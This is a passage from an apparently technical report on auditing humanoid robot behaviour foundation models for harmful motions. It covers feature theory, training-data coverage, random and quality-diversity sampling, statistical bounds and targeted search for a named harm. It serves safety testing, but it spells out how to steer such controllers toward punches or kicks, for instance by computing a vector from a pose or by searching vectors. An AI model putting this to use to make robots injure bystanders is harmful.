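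The best features are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most. Ollivier measures this against a reference policy, such as the one that collected the training data. An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than that policy's average action. Among rewards of equal size, those with the largest advantages make the best features.

Suppose that the reference policy in the hub chooses the three rooms equally often and that somebody occasionally brings the robot back to H. For rewards that depend only on the room, one best pair of features is "A against the other two" and "B against C". The fitted harm reward is then 2/3 in C and −1/3 in A and B, so the robot goes to C on request, and a request for B takes it to B. All three requests now work, although the unexplained share is still a third. The better features prevent the accident but also allow the robot to carry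 out a request for harm, because a model that can distinguish the person's room from the others can be sent to that room as well as to the others.

For larger worlds, write P₀ for the matrix of transitions under the reference policy. The matrix

$$\Delta^{-1}=(I-\gamma P_0)^{-1}=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tP_0^t$$

contains the discounted visits from every starting point. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*, where the star marks the time-reversed version. An eigenfunction is a pattern over the states that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The leading ones here describe broad, long-range differences between states. With γ close to zero, fine short-range differences matter most.

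FB's features are similar but not identical to these. Ollivier suggests that this similarity may be why FB did well in Touati and colleagues' comparison, as did Laplacian features, which come from a related formula. The theory doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the ideal features, and it assumes that policies stay close to the reference policy. A controller that can do backflips after training on random movements may have policies that are far from the reference policy.

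A Bellman gap is the mismatch between a predicted value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ollivier also proves that, for successor features, the average gap over random tasks depends only on the number of independent features, not on their quality. An auditor therefore can't use it to judge which of two models with 256 independent features each covers more tasks.

If a humanoid's features are close to Ollivier's optimum, they probably represent slow, lasting differences better than brief ones. Standing in a forbidden zone would then have a small unexplained share, and a tenth-of-a-second punch would have a large one. A test schedule based on the share alone would leave the punch until late, so the auditor should also weigh each harm by the injury it could cause.

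## How training data and imitation narrow the range

A model can have features that single out a harmful state and still be unable to reach it, because it has to learn how from experience. For a humanoid BFM, that experience includes recordings of people and everything the simulated body did during training, so an auditor who examines only the recordings will miss most of it.

### Counting hazards in the experience

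Tirinzoni and colleagues used about 29 hours of recordings for Meta Motivo and ran the simulated body for 30 million steps, which comes to 278 hours at 30 steps a second. The gap is wider for BFM-Zero, for which Li and colleagues used 2.4 hours of recordings and about 192 million simulated steps, or more than 1,000 hours.

The forward-backward networks learn from these simulated steps to predict which states the controller will visit. Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero each kept only about 5 million steps in storage at a time, which by the end of training was a sixth of Meta Motivo's experience and under 3% of BFM-Zero's. The developer would therefore do better to run the harm predicates during training and log the counts than to hand over whatever is left in storage.

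The log should count separate events as well as states. At 50 steps a second, a punch lasting a tenth of a second fills five states, so a thousand "fast fist" states could be 200 punches or one long glitch in the simulator. The log should also record what the body was doing just before each event, because a punch that always starts from a fighting stance is harder to reach from ordinary walking.

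Some hazards, such as falls, are certain to occur in training. Tirinzoni and colleagues started 20% of training episodes from random falling positions, and Li and colleagues started 30% that way, so training would have included falls even if nobody in the recordings had fallen. Collisions with people can't be counted, because the states describe only the robot's own body. Instead, the auditor has to count movements that would be dangerous if somebody were close.

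### Behaviours nobody recorded

Suppose one recording shows a robot walking from a door to a table and sitting down, and another shows a robot standing at the table and swinging its arm. Neither shows a robot coming through the door and swinging at whoever is at the table, but the two recordings can be joined to produce that behaviour because both include standing at the table.

The training loss joins trajectories because it builds each state's predicted visits from those of the state that follows. The prediction at the table includes the arm swing, so the prediction at the door does too. If the table is 100 steps from the door and γ is 0.98, the swing counts for about 13% as much at the door as at the table, which can still be enough to make walking to the table the best choice.

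An auditor can look for such joins by grouping similar states and drawing an arrow between groups for every transition in the data. The auditor then marks the hazardous groups and traces the arrows backwards from them. Every group reached this way is a candidate for a simulator test. Grouping too coarsely produces false joins, for instance between standing still and running past the same spot, so the comparison of states has to include speed. This is ordinary graph search, but nobody seems to have tried it on a BFM.

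Controllers can join short recorded trips into longer ones, although less well over long distances. Tirinzoni and colleagues used maze recordings in which a simulated ant makes only short trips, then tested it on longer ones. An FB model trained on the recordings alone reached 67% of the goals in a medium maze and 28% in a large one. FB-CPR, the training method behind Meta Motivo, reached 90% and 53%, but it could also explore the maze for itself.

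### When the data support every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) work out how much experience is enough for every possible request. Their agent explores without any reward. Afterwards it receives rewards, which an adversary may choose, and has to find a good policy for each one from the stored data. With probability at least 1 − p, it succeeds for all of them if the number of episodes reaches

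$$K = c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right],\qquad \iota=\log\frac{SAH}{p\,\epsilon}$$

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. ε is the shortfall in return that one is willing to accept, and c is a constant the theorem doesn't specify.

For each state and time step, the algorithm sets an artificial reward for being in that state at that time and trains policies to get there. Once there, the policies act at random. The agent then collects data by picking among these policies, counts how often each action leads to each next state, and uses the resulting table to plan.

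The hub from the previous section has four states, three actions and two steps. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, ι is about 8.5, so the first term comes to 1.3 million and the second to 600 million, both multiplied by c. Yet anyone who knew that each action always leads to the same room could learn this world in three episodes. The bound shows how the need for data grows, but it is useless as a sample size. The growth rate people usually quote, H⁵S²A/ε², covers only the first term, which in the hub is larger than the second only when ε falls below about 0.00006.

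Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. For a single reward known in advance, the figure is SAH²/ε². Covering every reward therefore takes roughly S times as many episodes as covering one. Once a developer has run those episodes, harmful rewards need no further exploration, including those nobody has thought of.

The guarantee leaves out states that no policy reaches often. In the hub, the cut-off ε/(2SH²) is about 0.3%. Missing a state below the cut-off hardly changes the return, but an injury in one run out of 400 would also fall below it. For severe harms, ε should be much smaller.

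None of this carries over directly to a humanoid, because the theorem is tabular, meaning it needs enough examples of each action in each separate state. Describing the G1 only by whether each of its 29 joints is more or less than half bent already gives 537 million states, and S² is about 3 × 10¹⁷. With exact angles and speeds, hardly any state would occur twice. Neural networks manage with far less data because they generalise between similar states, but they can generalise wrongly, and the theorem can't be used to predict when. Broad coverage is a good reason to suspect that a controller can produce a harmful behaviour, but a gap in the data is a weaker reason to think it can't.

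### Exploratory and narrow data

In 2022 Yarats and colleagues released ExORL, a benchmark whose datasets come from agents that explored without a task. It lets researchers change the data while keeping the method and test tasks the same. It has become the usual test bed for zero-shot methods.

The differences are large. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on four ExORL datasets and on random samples of 100,000 transitions from each. The table gives scores out of 1,000 for a simulated four-legged robot. RND and PROTO are both exploration methods, and RND seeks unfamiliar states.

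| Training data | FB | VCFB | MCFB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, full | 671 | 609 | 684 | 725 |
| RND, 100,000 transitions | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| PROTO, full | 222 | 185 | 219 | 389 |
| PROTO, 100,000 transitions | 198 | 106 | 240 | 181 |

Plain FB loses two thirds of its score when PROTO data replaces RND data. (These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so a finished model would probably do somewhat worse.)

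Poor data causes problems partly because it leads to overestimation. To train on a recorded step, FB uses the network's prediction of what would follow from the policy's next action. If nobody tried that action in that state, the prediction is a guess. The policy picks whichever action looks best, so it tends to pick actions that the network overestimates, and the next round of training builds on those overestimates.

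Jeen, Bewley and Cullen proposed two conservative versions of FB in 2024. Both lower predictions for untried actions and raise them for recorded ones. VCFB does this to the predicted values, and MCFB to the predicted visits. Neither helps consistently in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues.

BREEZE, their own method, learns values only from recorded actions. Its ideal policy is

$$\pi_z(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z-V(s,z)]\big)$$

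where μ is how often the data contain action a in state s, V is the value of the best recorded action there, and α controls how strongly the policy favours valuable actions. BREEZE also uses larger, attention-based networks, and a diffusion model to represent the policy. On the small RND sample it scores 474 to FB's 176, so a poor result with one training method says little about what the same data could support with another.

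If μ is zero for an action, the policy never takes it. This is a safety property for single actions, but it doesn't prevent joins, since every step in the door-and-table example is a recorded action. Rare actions can also become common. Suppose that in some state the data contain a step back 99% of the time and a shove 1% of the time, and a user's reward makes the shove worth 100 points more. With α = 0.05, the paper's default for ExORL, the shove's weight increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the policy shoves 60% of the time. BREEZE then draws several candidate actions and uses the one with the highest predicted value, which makes shoves even more frequent.

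Data can also affect which requests a model practises. Most zero-shot methods train on random vectors, and Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes much of the training. They prove that for a random z of length 1 in d dimensions, the expected variance in return between policies is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\,J(\pi,z)\big]=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

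The λs measure how much the body's possible behaviours differ along each direction of feature space. If they add up to 50, the variance of the policies' scores on a typical training task is 1 with 50 dimensions and 0.05 with 1,000. With 1,000, all policies score nearly the same, and the network can't learn which is better.

One remedy is to sample random segments from the data, compute the vector on which each segment scores highest, and draw training vectors from a distribution fitted to these. On three simulated bodies with RND data, this raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average, with improvements in 13 of 15 comparisons. Mixing random vectors back in mostly made the results worse.

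Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that feasible but rarely observed behaviours may be underrepresented. For an audit, this means that a harmful movement gets more practice if it is common in the data and probably less if it is absent. They tested only ordinary locomotion tasks, so the size of either effect on harmful requests is unknown.

### What pulls on a humanoid's policy

Exploration alone doesn't get far with a humanoid. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained plain FB without recordings, the simulated body learned to get roughly upright but couldn't stay there, and it reached none of 50 test poses. METRA, the skill discovery method, did no better, and the body learned to fall over and lie still in different positions. Without recordings, the body would not learn to walk competently, or to kick competently enough to be a concern, so imitation widens the repertoire as well as narrowing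 it.

BFM-Zero's policy network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^{\top}z+\lambda_D\,Q_D+\lambda_R\,Q_R\big]$$

FB-CPR has the first two terms and lacks the third.

| Term | What it pulls towards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| F⊤z | A high return on whatever reward z represents | Whether the reward is harmful |
| Q_D, the discriminator critic | States like those in the recordings that match z | Whether the recorded motion was dangerous |
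| Q_R, the penalty critic (BFM-Zero only) | Movements that the physical robot can perform reliably | People and objects nearby |

The discriminator D is a network trained to distinguish recorded clips from the controller's own behaviour. Each clip first gets its usual demonstration vector. D then takes a state paired with a vector and estimates the probability that the pair came from a clip. The policy's reward for each state is log(D/(1 − D)). If a state is four times as common in the matching clips as in the controller's behaviour, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39. If it is a quarter as common, the reward is −1.39. Q_D predicts the discounted total of these rewards.

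Because the discriminator also receives the vector as input, it discourages kicking when the vector matches walking clips but rewards states that look like a proper kick when the vector matches a kicking clip. If the recordings include an attack, this term improves the attack.

The penalty critic covers six things: joints near their limits, abrupt changes in action, contact between the robot's own parts, tilted feet, rolled ankles and slipping feet. The penalty on abrupt actions might soften a punch somewhat, but none of these penalties depends on where a person is. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the penalties made little difference in simulation but made the real robot highly unstable.

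It's hard to say which of the three terms influences the controller most. BFM-Zero weights the discriminator critic at 0.05 and the penalty critic at 0.02, but the three terms have different scales. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed F⊤z from FB-CPR, performance dropped on both rewards and motion tracking, so the controller does more than imitate.

### What the two controllers learned

Meta Motivo's recordings come from AMASS, which combines 15 motion-capture collections. Tirinzoni and colleagues used 8,902 motions for training and held back 990. Many of the motions are walks and everyday actions, and others include dancing, handball and throwing. The researchers removed motions that involve objects, such as stepping onto boxes. This doesn't necessarily remove dangerous motions, since the controller can't distinguish a punch at the air from a punch at someone.

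They compared the result with specialists, controllers trained separately for each task:

| Test | Meta Motivo | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards (average return over 300 steps) | 152 | 250 |
| 50 poses (reached) | 48% | 98% |
| 990 held-back motions (tracked throughout) | 83% | 94% |

These numbers suggest that a harmful request might work less well on Meta Motivo than on a controller trained for the purpose. However, a larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 66% of the poses. The hardest tasks, such as cartwheels and backflips, were missing altogether when z had 32 or 64 numbers.

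BFM-Zero learned from LAFAN1, a set of 40 recordings of several minutes each, which Li and colleagues adapted to the G1's proportions. Tracking error is the distance between actual and intended joint angles, taken over all 29 joints. In simulation, BFM-Zero's error was about half that of GMT, a controller built only for tracking, on both LAFAN1 and unfamiliar AMASS motions. On the real robot, its average error for six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in a simulator with varied physics. On reward-based tasks, the deployable model scored 26% below an idealised version that had complete information about the simulated body.

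The states used to interpret a reward also affected the resulting policy. In a separate set of tests, states from LAFAN1 gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from the controller's own experience worked better for less common requests, such as rotating, crouching and moving with a low pelvis. Harmful requests could fall into either group, so an auditor should compute each vector from both sources.

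Most of BFM-Zero's behaviours are not close copies of anything in its training data. Li and colleagues ran the controller on 1,000 random vectors and measured how far each resulting motion was from the nearest of 862 ten-second training clips. The most common distance was about 1.5, compared with about 0.6 when BFM-Zero is set to track a clip. However, a motion can be unlike every clip and still be ordinary.

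### Human-like motion can still hurt people

The argument that a controller trained to move like a person is safe enough has some merit, because people mostly move safely. Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo and the specialists, and for reward tasks they found Meta Motivo more human-like 83% of the time and the specialist 4%. A specialist will use any movement that scores, including wild ones that no person would make, and imitation suppresses many of these.

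But the recordings aren't all gentle. The 50 test poses that Tirinzoni and colleagues took from AMASS include a martial-arts stance, the preparation for a front kick, and a high side kick. Meta Motivo reached the stance every time, the kick preparation 57% of the time, and the side kick never. Failing the side kick is weak evidence that it can't kick, because it had to hold the pose without moving, which is mostly a matter of balance. Li and colleagues identify a group of LAFAN1 clips as "fall and get up", and their real robot tracked fighting motions.

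Labels like these are only a starting point, because the AMASS statistics list each collection's length but not its kinds of motion, and a clip filed under dance or sport can contain a high kick. Running the harm predicates on every frame, with an imaginary person placed at different distances, would give a much better inventory.

A controller trained only on non-violent recordings could still learn movements that are unsafe near people. Someone dancing in a crowded room sees the others and keeps their arms in. The recording captures the arm movements but not the dancer's awareness of other people, which made those movements safe. A dancing arm can easily exceed 1.5 metres per second, the limit for contact with a forearm in the earlier collision example.

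The same applies to recovering from a push. The few running steps that BFM-Zero takes after a shove protect the robot, but they can also carry it into a bystander.

Tirinzoni and colleagues wrote a reward for standing upright with the right ankle above 1.2 metres, which is about chest height on an adult standing in front of the controller's body. Meta Motivo raised its leg in a way they describe as closely resembling human behaviour.

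## Sampling behaviours without a target

The checks so far mostly start from a harm the auditor has already thought of. With sampling, the auditor sends the controller many random requests and looks for harm in whatever the robot does. This can reveal harms nobody had listed and gives an estimate of how often they occur, though the estimate depends heavily on how the requests are drawn.

The procedure has six steps:

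1. Choose a distribution of requests, either over the vectors z or over rewards that the model turns into vectors.
2. Draw a request and a starting state, such as standing, walking or lying on the floor, and run the frozen controller for a fixed time.
3. Apply every harm predicate to the full recording.
4. Summarise the recording in a few numbers, called a behaviour descriptor.
5. Group recordings that have similar descriptors.
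6. Report the rate of each harm, how much of the range of descriptors the runs covered, and how uncertain both figures are.

The predicates come before the summary because a summary can leave out a harm. Nobody seems to have published the whole procedure for a BFM. Li and colleagues didn't check their 1,000 random BFM-Zero motions for danger.

### Four meanings of "random"

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) describes four priors, which are probability distributions over the rewards users might request. They are meant for training, but an auditor can also sample from them.

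| Prior | One random request | What it makes common |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | An independent random reward in every state | States that are rare in the training data |
| Smooth | Random rewards that change little between consecutive recorded states | Conditions that last, such as lying down |
| Goal-reaching | A reward in one stored state and nowhere else | Poses, in proportion to their share of the data |
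| Scattered | Rewards in several stored states, with random weights that may be negative | Reaching some states while avoiding others |

The white-noise prior gives a reward r the probability density

$$\beta(r)\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_s\rho(s)\,r(s)^2\Big)$$

where ρ(s) is the state's share of the training data. The reward in each state therefore has a variance of 1/ρ(s), so the rarest states get the largest rewards and penalties.

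An auditor can sample from this white-noise prior without writing any rewards. Ollivier proves that for successor features, the prior gives Gaussian vectors with covariance E[φφᵀ]⁻¹. The same reasoning applied to FB's inference rule gives a covariance of E[BBᵀ], which training keeps close to the identity matrix, so all directions are about equally likely. Sampling uniformly from BFM-Zero's sphere therefore amounts to assuming that users want white-noise rewards, which is not a neutral choice.

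The smooth prior replaces the sum in the exponent with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t)^2\big]$$

where α is a small positive number. Suppose that punches lasting five steps and crouches lasting 50 steps each take up 1% of the data. The robot starts and stops punching ten times as often as it starts and stops crouching, so the first term is ten times as large for a reward that singles out punches. Such rewards are therefore less likely under this prior.

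To see how much the choice matters, suppose a robot can reach any of ten states and stay there, and its model represents every reward exactly. Nine states are harmless and each makes up 11% of the training data. The tenth is hazardous and makes up 1%. Under the goal-reaching prior, the robot goes to the hazardous state in 1% of draws. Under the white-noise prior, it goes wherever the reward is highest. The reward in the hazardous state has a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 3 for each of the others, and it is the highest in about 33% of draws. The controller is the same in both cases, so an auditor should report a separate rate for each prior. (With scattered rewards, the rate approaches the white-noise figure as the number of rewarded states grows.)

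Priors also influence what a model learns. VISR combines skill discovery with successor features. It draws a random z, trains a policy for the reward φ(s)ᵀz, and then changes the features so that this reward rises in the states the policy visits. Its designers wanted distinguishable skills, but Ollivier proves that VISR also comes very close to maximising average performance under the white-noise prior, differing only in how it scales z and φ.

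This objective can make skills too specialised, because states that a policy already visits become more rewarding, which leads it to visit them even more. Ollivier gives the example of a world where the agent can jump to any state and the model has a single feature. The best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else, so the agent only goes to one of those two states. An auditor who sampled this model a thousand times would see two behaviours and could reasonably conclude that there are no others. A model trained in the same world on goal-reaching requests could visit every state. Ollivier suggests mixing priors during training to reduce the problem, but says it is unclear how far this helps.

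### Drawing vectors in 256 dimensions

Random draws almost never land near a particular vector. In d dimensions, the share of directions whose cosine with a chosen z is at least t obeys

$$\Pr(\cos\ge t)\le e^{-dt^2/2}$$

With d = 256 and t = 0.5, the probability of a draw that close is at most e⁻³², or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a million runs a day, an auditor would wait more than 200,000 years on average to see one.

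Sampling would be useless if every behaviour needed its own direction, but many different vectors may produce the same behaviour. If a motion depended on only ten of the 256 dimensions, about 6% of random draws would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with a given vector, measured in those ten dimensions. An auditor can find out how large a region produces a known behaviour by moving its vector in random directions and noting when the motion changes.

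### Describing what the robot did

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) described each gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Allowing five values for each leg gives 15,625 combinations, and they found about 13,000 different gaits in simulation. When they damaged the real robot, it searched this collection by trial and error and typically took about a minute to find a gait that worked.

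Averages like these suit walking but can miss brief harmful movements. In a ten-second run at 50 steps a second, a five-step punch at 6 metres per second raises the average fist speed by at most 0.06 metres per second. An audit would probably do better to use maximum fist speed, greatest reach, lowest pelvis height and distance travelled.

A network can also learn the descriptor. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, compressed a four-legged robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers. They warn that the inputs must be chosen carefully, because leaving out the rear legs would probably make rear-leg movement less varied. Similarly, a humanoid descriptor that left out the arms would group a wave with a punch. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies choosing the descriptor,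 success test and score as the main difficulty in designing such searches.

A grid of descriptors soon becomes unmanageable as more numbers are added to each descriptor. Twelve numbers with five possible values each give 244 million cells. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) instead divides the space into a fixed number of regions, each containing the points nearest to one centre. The auditor can then choose the number of regions to suit the number of runs.

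### Archives that reach the corners

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each as good as possible of their kind. Researchers in this field call such a collection of behaviours a behavioural repertoire. For a BFM, the repertoire is everything the controller can produce, so "archive" is a clearer word for the stored behaviours.

A widely used algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. Adapted to a frozen controller, it would work like this:

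1. Run a few hundred random vectors and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and slightly change its vector.
3. Run the changed vector, then compute its descriptor and a score, such as peak fist speed.
4. Store the new vector if its cell is empty or if it beats the score of the vector already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

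The archive reaches unusual behaviours because it keeps intermediate ones. Suppose a dangerous movement needs a low pelvis, a raised arm and a fast fist, and each feature appears independently in 1% of random vectors. Random sampling needs a million draws on average to find a vector with all three. Suppose also that a small change to a vector adds a missing feature 1% of the time and keeps the features already present. A search that always starts from the best vector so far needs about 100 tries per feature, or 300 in total. MAP-Elites would need more because it picks its starting cells at random, but still far fewer than a million. The advantage disappears if small changes to z produce unrelated motions, so an auditor should first check whether they do.

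In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared archive-based search with other search methods on three models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They varied 25 numbers that set the scene's object positions, lighting, colours and camera, rather than a latent vector. Each method had 3,200 runs to find scenes where the model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

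Random changes close to the normal scene produced similar scenes, in which the two stronger models seldom failed. A search that only maximised failures found many on two of the models, but they clustered around a few configurations. The archive found more varied scenes on all three models and the largest number on the most robust one. This model succeeded in 98% of normal trials, but in only 38% of trials in archive scenes held back for testing.

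Sampling evenly over the whole permitted range did badly for a different reason. Many of the scenes were so strange that the models always failed, and for one model this method found no usable scenes. An auditor who draws extreme vectors or starting states could have a similar problem, with most runs ending in the same fall.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the scenes in their archive by two numbers computed from the model's internal activity. These numbers captured only about half of the variation, so differences in the other half could go unnoticed.

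Archives also work on physical robots. Grillotti and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, using five hours of real-world data. Their method, URSA, keeps an archive of 4,096 skills. When it finds a new skill, it adds it and removes whichever skill is closest to its neighbour, which spreads the collection out. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times the range of average joint angles covered by the skills of two other methods. URSA excludes states that its designers define as unsafe, so the archive doesn't list all the harmful things the robot could do.

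URSA also shows why an auditor should record what the robot does rather than what the vector was meant to make it do. When the researchers requested specific speeds, the errors grew as those speeds moved further from zero, probably because the robot could reach some speeds briefly but not sustain them.

An archive's contents don't show how often a behaviour occurs. If a tenth of the cells contain a harmful movement, the rate among random requests could still be one in a million, because the algorithm is designed to fill rare cells. Mouret and Clune point out that an empty cell can mean either that no solution belongs there or that the search failed to find one.

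### What a clean sample shows

If harm has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that receives a thousand requests a day could cause harm three times a day. An auditor needs about 30,000 runs without harm to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

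The bound applies only to the chosen distribution of requests and starting states, in that simulator, with those weights.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose an auditor tries 100 vectors from ten starting states each. If harm depends only on the vector, these 1,000 runs contain only 100 independent samples, and the bound is 3%. Testing for more harms also raises the bounds. With 1,000 independent runs and 20 predicates, each bound must rise to about 0.6% for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

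### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A sample can also show how incomplete it is. Suppose 1,000 runs fall into 180 groups, of which 40 contain a single run and 25 contain two. If many groups have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. The probability that the next run belongs to a new group, known as the missing mass, is approximately

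$$\hat M_0=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{40}{1000}=4\%$$

where f₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes related estimators for the number of unseen groups. One is Chao's, a lower bound that also uses f₂, the number of groups seen exactly twice. Here it gives f₁²/(2f₂) = 32, so at least 32 or so further groups probably share the missing 4%.

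These figures are rough. *NOVA* (2026) puts the error in the Good–Turing estimate on the order of 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 runs. *NOVA* also stresses that the estimate applies only to the process that generated the sample, so a different prior would have a different missing mass. Coarser groups lower the estimate even if the robot stays the same. For example, an auditor who sorts every run into one of three groups will soon have no group with only one run, so the estimate will be zero.

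The auditor should count each ten-second run as one sample, rather than each of its 500 states, because consecutive states are strongly related. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that the known guarantees for Good–Turing on such sequences hold only under restrictive conditions.

A single run is also little evidence that a group of behaviours is safe. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts missing mass to deployed machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of observations for each situation. An auditor could similarly require, for example, 20 runs per group and report the total probability of the groups with fewer.

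### Making rare harms appear more often

In importance sampling, the auditor draws more requests or conditions from places where harm seems likely, then corrects for having done so. If P is the distribution of interest and q is the one actually used, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 if the run was harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harm occurs in 0.1% of ordinary runs, so that 1,000 runs would contain one case on average. If q makes all the harmful cases 200 times as likely, about 200 runs are harmful and each has a weight of 0.005. The estimate is 200 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.1%, as before, but it now uses 200 cases, not one.

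q may give too little probability to some harmful region. If no harmful run were drawn from that region, the estimate would usually be too low, but a single one would have an enormous weight and dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights with a defensive mixture, which takes some of the draws from the ordinary distribution. If half the draws come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

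He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling on a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. They counted a run as a failure if, for example, the body dropped below 15 centimetres, tilted by more than about 74 degrees or hit something with more than 80 newtons. They used a network trained on earlier runs to choose bumps and hollows in the ground that were likely to cause a failure. From about 120,000 weighted runs, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need about 2,800 runs to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred.

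Weighting is less effective with small samples. From 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm trying to put a banana on a plate, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. The weights were so uneven that the trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested it on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The agent gets more reward for errors that real sensors are likely to make and loses reward if the vehicles don't collide. The researchers compared this method with a diffusion model that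 learns to generate varied sensor errors leading to a collision.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both search methods first trained on about 1,000 runs. The other methods showed that the planner has real weaknesses, which is consistent with the upper bound of 0.15% from the ordinary sample alone.

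The 94.6% is the success rate of the search, not the truck's accident rate. The agent's errors were far less probable than the diffusion model's, and its collisions mostly repeated a few patterns. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and came from errors about as likely as those in ordinary sampling. It makes sense to use both methods, the agent to find out with little computation whether a failure exists and the diffusion model to look for different kinds of failure.

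Nobody seems to have tried either method on a BFM. A sensible first test would keep an ordinary request, such as walking to a door, fixed and let the agent choose sensor errors, pushes or loads within realistic limits.

### Accidents and deliberate requests

To test for accidents, an auditor would ideally sample from the requests users actually send. Few robots have logs of these yet, so an auditor might combine everyday poses, clips and rewards and run them with realistic loads and starting states. Vectors drawn evenly from the sphere are a poor substitute. If no vector is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, 1,000 trials without an accident still limit the accident rate to 3%. But if all the real requests lie within 60 degrees of one vector, they occupy less than e⁻³² of the sphere. Some vectors are then more than ten trillion times as likely in real use as in the test,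 so the test no longer gives a useful limit on the accident rate.

A clean sample is also very little evidence about deliberate requests, because someone seeking a particular harm doesn't draw vectors at random. With an FB model, they can put one pose through B and get its vector immediately, even if random sampling would take 200,000 years to come close.

Finding a harm in the sample is much more informative than finding none. If four of 1,000 random runs contain a dangerous kick, anyone who can send raw vectors and watch the robot should find one after about 250 tries, without knowing anything else about the model.

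## Searching for a named behaviour and measuring its cost

Someone who wants a particular kick can request it, watch the robot and adjust the vector until the kick improves, instead of waiting for one to turn up among random vectors. An auditor can do the same in a simulator and record the cost of each attempt.

### The order of attempts

It makes sense to begin with whatever takes the least effort:

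1. Describe the harm once, as a reward, pose or clip, and run the vector that the model computes.
2. Describe it in other ways, for instance with a constant added to the reward, a pose in place of a reward, or a new sample of stored states.
3. Search for a better vector, starting from the best one so far.
4. Search again from random vectors.
5. Fine-tune the network's weights.

Trying a description takes little time. For Meta Motivo, Tirinzoni and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to label stored states with a new reward, compute the vector and run the policy for 300 steps. At that speed, auditors can try 30 descriptions of a kick in six minutes, so they have little excuse for trying only one.

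Starting the search from random points guards against a bad translation. If the model's features barely represent the harm, every description of it may translate to the wrong part of the sphere, and a search that starts there may stay there.

The auditor should fix the budget for each step in advance, because someone who hopes a harm isn't there may stop searching for it too early. A search succeeds when its best vector produces the harm often enough in fresh runs from ordinary starting states, for example 20 times out of 20 if τ is 0.8. Otherwise it continues until the budget runs out. If the scores level off before then, the auditor can use the remaining episodes for another random start. If 20 independent starts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another would succeed is still 14%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 failures.

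For every attempt, including the failures, the auditor should log:

- the saved version of the network, the simulator settings and the harm predicate
- the exact reward, pose or clip, and the stored states that the model used to interpret it
- the starting vector, the final vector and the score of each episode
- the labels, episodes, simulator resets, GPU-hours and working hours, including any spent on tuning the search
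- the results of the fresh runs

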